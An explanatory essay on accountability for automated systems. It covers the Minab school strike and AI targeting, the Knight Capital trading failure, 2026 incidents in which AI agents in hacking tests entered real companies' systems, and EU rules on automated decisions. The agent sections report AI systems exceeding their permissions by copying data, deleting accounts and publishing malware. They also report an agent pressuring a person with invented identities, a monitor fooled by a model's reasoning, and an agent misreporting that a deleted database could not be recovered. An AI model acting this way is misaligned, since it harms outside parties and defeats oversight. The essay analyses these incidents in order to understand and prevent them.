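Newsweek calls Minab an example of "AI-linked miscalculation", and O'Connor writes that press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. More detail supports the claims about outdated intelligence and ignored warnings than the claim about AI. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, but Just Security notes that officials thought this unlikely.

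Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. According to The New York Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). The US government also said in a lawsuit that month that it had used Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*).

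In the spring, Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that the company has since said there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That is consistent with what is publicly known, but only the Pentagon could supply such evidence. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven imported the old label and gave it "a false aura of analytical confidence". In that case, the program would have worked as designed and still made the error harder to spot.

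Newswav reports that the US may not record whether it used AI in a particular strike, so even the Pentagon may be unable to tell. This makes Amodei's ignorance more understandable, but an AI company that cannot find out how the military used its model also cannot correct it.

A later experiment suggests the risk is real. In November 2026 the testing company Vals reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 per cent of simulated trials (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, 2026). The military did not have this model in February, so the test cannot explain the Minab strike.

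### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Three principles of the law of war apply to any target list, whether people or software compiled it. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives and, when in doubt, to presume that a school is civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to take constant care to spare civilians. The US has not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules in detail, but lawyers widely regard the relevant parts as binding custom.

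The proportionality test depends heavily on the other two. If planners believe a building is a military store with nobody inside, they expect no civilian deaths and the strike passes the test. Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were in the Minab school. Software that estimates civilian harm more precisely would have made no difference if someone had recorded the wrong building type.

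Precaution is therefore the most important principle here. Which precautions are feasible depends on the time and resources available, so a soldier under fire has to verify less than a planner with months to spare. A fast tempo is not in itself an excuse for checking less, because a commander who chooses to strike 1,000 targets in a day, when 500 would have left time to check them, has also chosen how much verification is feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

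Lawyers disagree about whether the strike was also a crime. An early Just Security analysis argued that a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, which an outdated database entry would not establish. A more realistic charge was dereliction of duty under US military law, for which negligence is enough.

In September 2026 the UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that missed the base, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission treated recklessness as sufficient and called the failure to identify the school "beyond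 mere negligence". The finding therefore does not mean that officers knew they were aiming at children.

The disagreement is partly about what commanders must have known or intended, so the reported database warnings are directly relevant. An officer who dismisses a warning that intelligence is old may not know that a building is a school, but knowingly takes the risk that it is no longer what the database lists it as. That is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings, which are not legally binding.

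### An inquiry that stayed secret

By late November 2026 the Pentagon had still not released its own findings. Its investigators had submitted a report to Central Command in April, an official told CNN in a story carried by KEYT. The official blamed the delay on further investigation of failures that went back years and involved several layers of the organisation. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Kaine asked for answers by 14 August, including who else still had to sign off on the report. The UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, Shalev reports.

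An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. A complicated chain of decisions is therefore a better reason for a longer inquiry than for publishing nothing.

If the press accounts are accurate, there was no responsibility gap at Minab, because an analyst had doubted the label, the database showed a warning, and a senior officer could have refused to add the target. In Robodebt, officials also ignored clear warnings, but Australia's Royal Commission could compel them to explain themselves in public. No comparable body has done so for Minab. Families in Minab cannot vote in US elections, so they have even less influence over the Pentagon than welfare recipients had over their own government.

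### Fewer mistakes or more strikes

Human targeting also has a bad record. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Software could compare every target with current maps, school registers and new satellite images without getting tired. A program that searched for signs of a playground might well have saved the pupils in Minab.

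Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. It is technically plausible that AI could save lives, but that depends on militaries wanting something other than speed.

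The opposing argument is that commanders strike more when targets take less work to produce. If a target takes weeks of work, an army saves the effort for important ones. Officers told +972 that before the war, Israel reserved planned strikes on militants' homes for senior commanders, each of whom required a long investigation, and that it extended these strikes to junior members after the war began. This is the best evidence that software can lower the threshold for a strike, though the Hamas attack of October 2023 also made the army willing to accept far more civilian deaths, and may have led to a similar decision without Lavender.

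A simple calculation shows how the two effects compete. The expected number of mistaken strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate:

- 100 strikes with a 2 per cent error rate: 2 mistakes
- 1,000 strikes with a 1 per cent error rate: 10 mistakes

If the number of strikes rises tenfold, the error rate has to fall by more than 90 per cent before the total number of mistakes falls. But if an army would eventually have struck the same 1,000 targets without the software, halving the error rate halves the mistakes. The effect on total mistakes therefore depends largely on whether faster software lengthens the target list or only helps the army get through it sooner.

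Iran offers some evidence for each side. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, so Maven had not produced an endless supply of targets. But the 13,000 targets struck in the first month may have included many that earlier planners would have considered too minor to strike. The speed did not bring a quick victory. The war was still going on nine months later, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A short war might have justified some extra risk of error on the first day by sparing civilians later, but this war went on too long to provide that justification.

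### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows the level to vary with the weapon and situation. A ship's gun has to shoot down an incoming missile within seconds, so it would be unreasonable to demand as much deliberation as for a strike on a building.

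The policy is much less useful for target lists. Probasco describes Maven as a decision-support system, in which soldiers choose targets and the chain of command approves them. By that description, a human has judged every strike, even if the judgment took 20 seconds. The directive sets no minimum time for review, does not specify what the approving officer must see, and does not require the officer to reject targets at any particular rate.

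Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In 2026 the company refused to replace these restrictions with permission for "any lawful use". The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply classified networks. A supplier can check power by refusing, as subordinates can, but this check is weak if competitors are ready to take over. Anthropic's restrictions would also have permitted the work Claude reportedly did in Iran, where people approved the strikes.

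Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (*The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

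The strike on Minab would have complied with Bessent's version, since a senior officer reportedly approved the target. A more useful agreement would require each military to record what software contributed to a strike, who approved it, how long they took, and the date of the latest image they checked. Neither country would let the other inspect these records, so compliance would be hard to verify, but each government could at least use them to investigate its own mistakes.

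## Software in situations its makers did not foresee: Knight Capital and AI agents

The school building in Minab had changed after someone entered it in a target database. Programs can fail in a similar way if their surroundings change and they keep doing what suited the old ones. In 2012 a stock-trading program at Knight Capital did this for 45 minutes and nearly destroyed the company. AI agents are programs in which a language model works on a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. In 2026 some of them entered real companies' computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations.

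### One server out of eight

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated how the router went wrong. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives this sequence:

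1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it, and it no longer knew when to stop.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. To switch the new function on, the programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete the old code.
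4. In late July a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed.
5. On 1 August orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers processed them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests.

Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the previous version is a sensible response to a bad update, but here the previous version contained Power Peg, so the flag activated it on those servers too.

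In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. That is roughly 19,000 trades per customer order and 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million.

From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Staff could have investigated before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw an enormous position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from.

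### Why Knight had to answer

Knight lost its own money, so it could not dispute that something had gone badly wrong. Investors rescued the firm within days with $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the following year. The exchanges also had a record of every trade, so the SEC could reconstruct the failure almost to the minute.

The law had also already made the broker responsible for preventing such a failure. Under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above a preset financial limit. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC therefore only had to show that the controls were inadequate. It did not have to prove that anyone intended the trades, or decide whether the technician, the programmers of 2005 or the managers deserved most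 of the blame.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss, so it probably mattered little to Knight by comparison, but it showed other brokers that the SEC would enforce the rule.

The rule was less effective at preventing failures. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive had not noticed it. Knight's reviewers had mostly listed existing controls and never asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without considering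 whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight's trades also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they would otherwise have had and some better. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

### Simulations connected to the internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where the model has to find secret information on a fictional organisation's computers. AI companies use such exercises to measure how dangerous a model's hacking skills are before release, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

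According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search. Three of the models looked elsewhere because they could no longer reach their intended target or had failed to get what they needed from it. Mythos 5, still pursuing its intended target, published a malicious software package because it expected one of the target's users to install it.

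| Model | What its reasoning made of the target | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Changed an outside system's settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | In the run studied most closely, a real company that belonged to the exercise | Copied user records and deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
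| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until near the end | Entered one outside company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it took them for participants in the exercise.

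Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems, while the original run had clearly described only about 1 per cent that way. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies whether the evidence was real and nobody had asked the original. But the original called what it saw simulated in 72 per cent of its steps, so it usually did take a position.

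Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it, because it had almost the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. When researchers asked who had given permission, the model answered every time that nobody had.

### How the intrusions came to light

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began on 23 July, identified three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April.

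The search missed the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and is now investigating all four. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It says it has notified every affected party. The people whose data the models copied or read presumably depend on those organisations to tell them.

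Irregular, the security company that built the tests, says that breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all one issue, as Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports. Like shared hiring software, a shared testing company can repeat a mistake at every customer. The customers handled disclosure differently:

- **Meta** announced on 6 August that a model had exploited a weakness in an outside service, and promised a report, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*.
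- **Google** confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, writes that the model stopped once it realised the companies were real and that Google contacted them. Gemini reportedly took no information, Kerns (2026) notes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

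Google had known about the intrusions since the end of July but felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Telling the victims matters more than telling the press, but public disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests.

A better-sealed test would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but some tests require internet access. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had acted against real people and organisations in tests where the institute had deliberately allowed such access. Ortutay reports that one agent invented online identities to pressure a person to approve malicious code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was involved in the institute's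 tests.

### Noticing a mistake and going on

Knight's router could not detect the error. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. Better connections between the two would have fixed the problem.

Evidence that the network was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to decide to publish the package, and added such evidence. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by the route it had planned.

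In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" believed what they were told. In September, it withdrew much of this defence. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The reruns are good evidence for the revised view, although they started from a conversation in which the model had already taken dozens of steps towards its goal.

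An agent's ability to notice a problem is still useful. The internal research model eventually stopped, whereas Power Peg would have continued for as long as it was connected. But when researchers replayed the moment when the model stopped, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of reruns, so the company it had entered may have been lucky that it stopped when it did.

An agent that keeps trying new methods is also harder to contain. Knight's router repeated one action, and disconnecting it would have stopped it. Mythos 5 spent more than a thousand steps trying to publish its package, switching to another method whenever one failed. A programmer who had listed every failure they could think of would probably have blocked some of these attempts and missed others.

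### What testing leaves out

Knight's new code worked correctly on every server that received it. A test of that code alone would have passed, because the failure came from combining a new use of the flag with a program that was supposed to have been removed.

More tests of the same kind would not necessarily help. Suppose an unusual situation occurs once in 100,000 uses and a system always fails in it. Someone who runs 10,000 randomly chosen tests has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and might reasonably report a perfect score. Over a million uses, the system will fail about ten times. If the designers never thought of the situation, their tests may exclude it altogether, and running more of those tests would not expose the failure.

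Anthropic's pre-release checks had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended limits. The company has since added one. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of the trials. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 per cent and 33 per cent respectively.

That is a large improvement, but the test can't separate two kinds of model. The newer models did serious harm only when their reasoning described the situation as simulated, and in the test it was. A model that behaves badly only in simulations would get the same score as one that also behaves badly in real situations because it wrongly concludes they are simulated. The second would be far more dangerous outside the laboratory.

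### Limits that work without a person watching

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the router. An employee had to watch a screen, know the limit (which the screen did not show) and act. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. The table shows what an automatic stop might have done, assuming the positions grew steadily and the loss grew in proportion.

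| Automatic limit on the position | Time until the router stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The router probably started more slowly, since only one server was faulty at first, so the real times would have been longer. Even so, a limit 100 times as high as Knight's would have prevented about 97 per cent of the loss. The firm could have set such a limit without foreseeing the reused flag, because it only needed to know how much it could afford to lose.

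Slow failures need a different remedy. The Claude runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone to intervene, but nobody was watching. One person working full time would need more than 23 years to read all 141,006 transcripts at 20 minutes each. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among them, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of reading a harmful one.

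Software can monitor automated systems, but it can also be misled. Anthropic tested an existing monitor, itself a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. A reviewer who relies on a system's own explanation will tend to repeat its mistakes, as Uber's reviewers in Kraków may have done. Anthropic says that newer monitors that block actions as they happen catch these incidents reliably.

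Agents also need a way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into someone else's system. With the internal research model, a timer switched off the target after 24 hours but left the agent running, so the agent looked for a replacement. When researchers later gave that model a working way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four steps of finding its target gone.

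Instructions are weaker than technical barriers. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90 per cent of reruns if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe a similar failure at the coding company Replit in 2025. A customer had told Replit's agent not to touch live data, but it deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent could not have done this without permission to change live data.

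The customer recovered the database, even though the agent had wrongly said this was impossible. Backups make deletion much less serious, but they don't help people whose private records someone has copied. Trades are hard to reverse because they involve another party. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. It therefore makes sense to let an agent take reversible actions freely, and to require approval from outside the agent before it publishes, pays, deletes or contacts a stranger.

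Such limits have drawbacks. A router that stops by mistake leaves customers' orders unfilled, and an agent that asks permission too often saves no time. In some settings, such as an aircraft in flight, stopping is itself dangerous. Staff also need to know beforehand what a safe state is. Knight's staff tried and failed to repair the router while it was still trading, when they should have disconnected it first.

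### Can accountability restrain an agent?

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that the threat of punishment cannot directly influence an AI system's decisions. Human operators know they could lose their jobs, professional standing or freedom for misusing authority, and this knowledge influences their decisions beforehand. An AI system has no career to lose and does not fear prison. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but this amounts to repairing a product. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around it, usually after the harm has occurred.

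Training can substitute for punishment in familiar situations, because a model will mostly avoid an action that developers have penalised often enough, whether or not it fears anything. But a person's fear of prosecution also applies to situations that nobody has trained them for. Mythos 5 raised the question of whether an exercise had reached a real company, but it lacked the strong personal reason to stop and ask that an employee would have had.

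Deterrence shouldn't be overrated, though. Knight's managers had their jobs, their reputations and $460 million at stake, a stronger incentive than almost any regulator could create, and they still left an obsolete program on a live server. Incentives cannot deter people from a mistake they don't know they are making. So although the argument is a good reason for outside controls on agents, people need such controls too.

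Giving AI systems something to lose would be a poor solution. DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. The paper proposes instead that the process that suggests an action should never be the only one that approves and audits it.

### Who should answer instead

Knight's router faced no consequences either, and nobody thought this excused the firm. DeBardeleben accepts that organisations should be accountable for AI systems, as they are for autopilots and medical devices, but adds that liability must lead to actual controls being in place before the system acts.

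Companies sometimes try to shift the blame for their automated systems' mistakes. Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong advice about a fare, was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded the passenger C$812. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no means of interrupting the agent. The permissions did matter, but Amazon decides how engineers get them and what an agent may do with them. Its rule that two people must approve such changes did not cover the agent.

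In the 2026 intrusions, the AI companies should answer to the victims first. They chose to run models without the usual safeguards, they had the transcripts, and they could have checked whether the tests were sealed. Sabin reports that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The victims had no part in those arrangements, so they should not have to work out which company misunderstood the other. An AI company that pays for the damage can try to recover some of the money from its contractor.

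Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This attitude is commendable, but it does not oblige the company to compensate anyone. In its September assessment, Anthropic also identified a human decision that probably contributed. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released another version, trained without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers removing the exercises a mistake. Given this decision and the unsealed tests, it is hard to argue that there is a responsibility gap.

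Strict liability could discourage companies from testing dangerous abilities, even though these tests exist to protect the public. A narrower duty modelled on the market access rule would avoid most of that problem. It would require a named executive to certify before each high-risk test that outside barriers work, and require the company to keep complete records and notify victims within a few days. Knight immediately suffered from its own failure, but an AI company may suffer no harm when its agent enters a stranger's database, so its duty to look for such intrusions cannot depend on the victim's complaint.

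## The right to a human decision: Article 22 of Europe's data protection law

When software refuses someone in the European Union a loan, a job or a benefit, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often gives them the right to have a person look at the case. The GDPR has been the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, but the idea goes back to a French law of 1978, and an EU directive of 1995 spread a version of it to the other member states.

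### Three conditions and three exceptions

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them seriously. The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment on credit scoring, divides this into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court reads it broadly.
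2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work.
3. The decision has legal effects or affects the person "similarly significantly". The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

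An organisation may still let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

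The "right to a human decision" is therefore often only a right to human review afterwards. A bank that relies on the contract exception can refuse a loan automatically, and a person has to review the refusal only if the applicant objects.

The word "solely" creates a larger gap, because Article 22 does not apply if a human reviewer really considers each case, however rarely the reviewer disagrees with the software. This gives companies a reason to employ reviewers even if the reviews improve nothing. Under EU regulators' 2018 guidance, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. By that test, Australia's aged-care tool would probably count as fully automated, since officials are not allowed to change the funding level. The Amsterdam appeal court found Uber's human reviews too superficial to count.

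The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. A regulator can therefore act against a company without waiting for the people affected to object.

### When a credit score is a decision

The Court's judgment concerned a woman, called OQ in the court papers, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

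If the Court had accepted this, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because the lender that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA said it had not made a decision.

The Court had to decide whether a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22. Nobody disputed that software produced the scores or that a loan refusal is serious enough for the article to apply, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The Court ruled that a score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, and the EU judges relied on this finding without examining it themselves.

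A bank can no longer avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal, because SCHUFA's calculation, which involves no human, now counts as a decision. The same reasoning could apply to hiring software in Europe if recruiters rarely read the applications it ranks low.

The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Suppose SCHUFA sends two banks the same scores. One bank refuses 98 per cent of applicants below a certain score, while the other checks those applicants' payslips and refuses 60 per cent. The ruling clearly covers the scores sent to the first bank but may not cover those sent to the second. Whether it covers SCHUFA's scores therefore depends on how each bank uses them, which SCHUFA may know little about.

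Under the ruling, Germany may still authorise credit scoring by law with proper safeguards, and the Court left German judges to decide whether the existing law was good enough. OQ had complained to the regulator in October 2018, more than five years before the ruling.

### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

A second case settled what an explanation has to contain. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her credit as insufficient. The customer, CK, won an order for more information in 2019, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing it decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough, although the information it had given her suggested that her credit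 was very good.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used and how. It may be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, since few people could follow either.

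This last option is useful but easy to abuse. In an invented example, an applicant has 580 points and needs 600. Living at the same address for two more years would add 30 points, and being over 30 years old would add 25. The company can truthfully say that either difference would have secured the contract, but citing age might invite a discrimination claim. If the company may choose which explanation to give, it will presumably cite the address.

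Someone outside the company therefore has to be able to check the whole calculation. The ruling helps because a company that claims a trade secret must now show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow a general exclusion like Austria's, under which trade secrets normally defeated a request for access.

### Britain loosens the rule, and the EU considers it

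Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, an online legal reference, says that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK.

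Companies no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. They can generally rely on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. In return, they must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The old approach now applies mainly to sensitive data.

This makes little difference to customers of a bank that could already use the contract exception, but it matters more where a company would have struggled to prove that automation was necessary. The Act defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the EU's law does, as one without "meaningful human involvement", which makes a token signature harder to defend.

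The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and state that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a customer can argue that a bank with loan officers does not need to automate refusals. The proposal would remove that argument.

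EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention a formality. Member governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have had doubts too. In March, EDRi welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

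The Council of the EU announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies among the position's main points, but not Article 22. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament settles its own position, and the existing article applies until they succeed.

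### What reviewers notice and what they miss

These laws assume that a human reviewer will catch the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight they require. Green adds that promising human oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets an agency blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

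Experiments on automation bias give this critique some support. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that pointed out events needing a response, but it missed six of them. Students without the computer noticed 97 per cent of those six events, while students with it noticed 59 per cent. The computer also gave some wrong instructions, which students followed about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

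Professionals make mistakes similar to those of students in a simulator, who have little training and nothing at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had made 12 of them wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
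|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so they might have made some of these mistakes anyway.

People may be deferring to advice whether or not it comes from a machine. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after reading a prediction of each teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow unfavourable advice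 from either source if it matched an ethnic stereotype. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern, but it took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which had probably made Dutch officials unusually careful.

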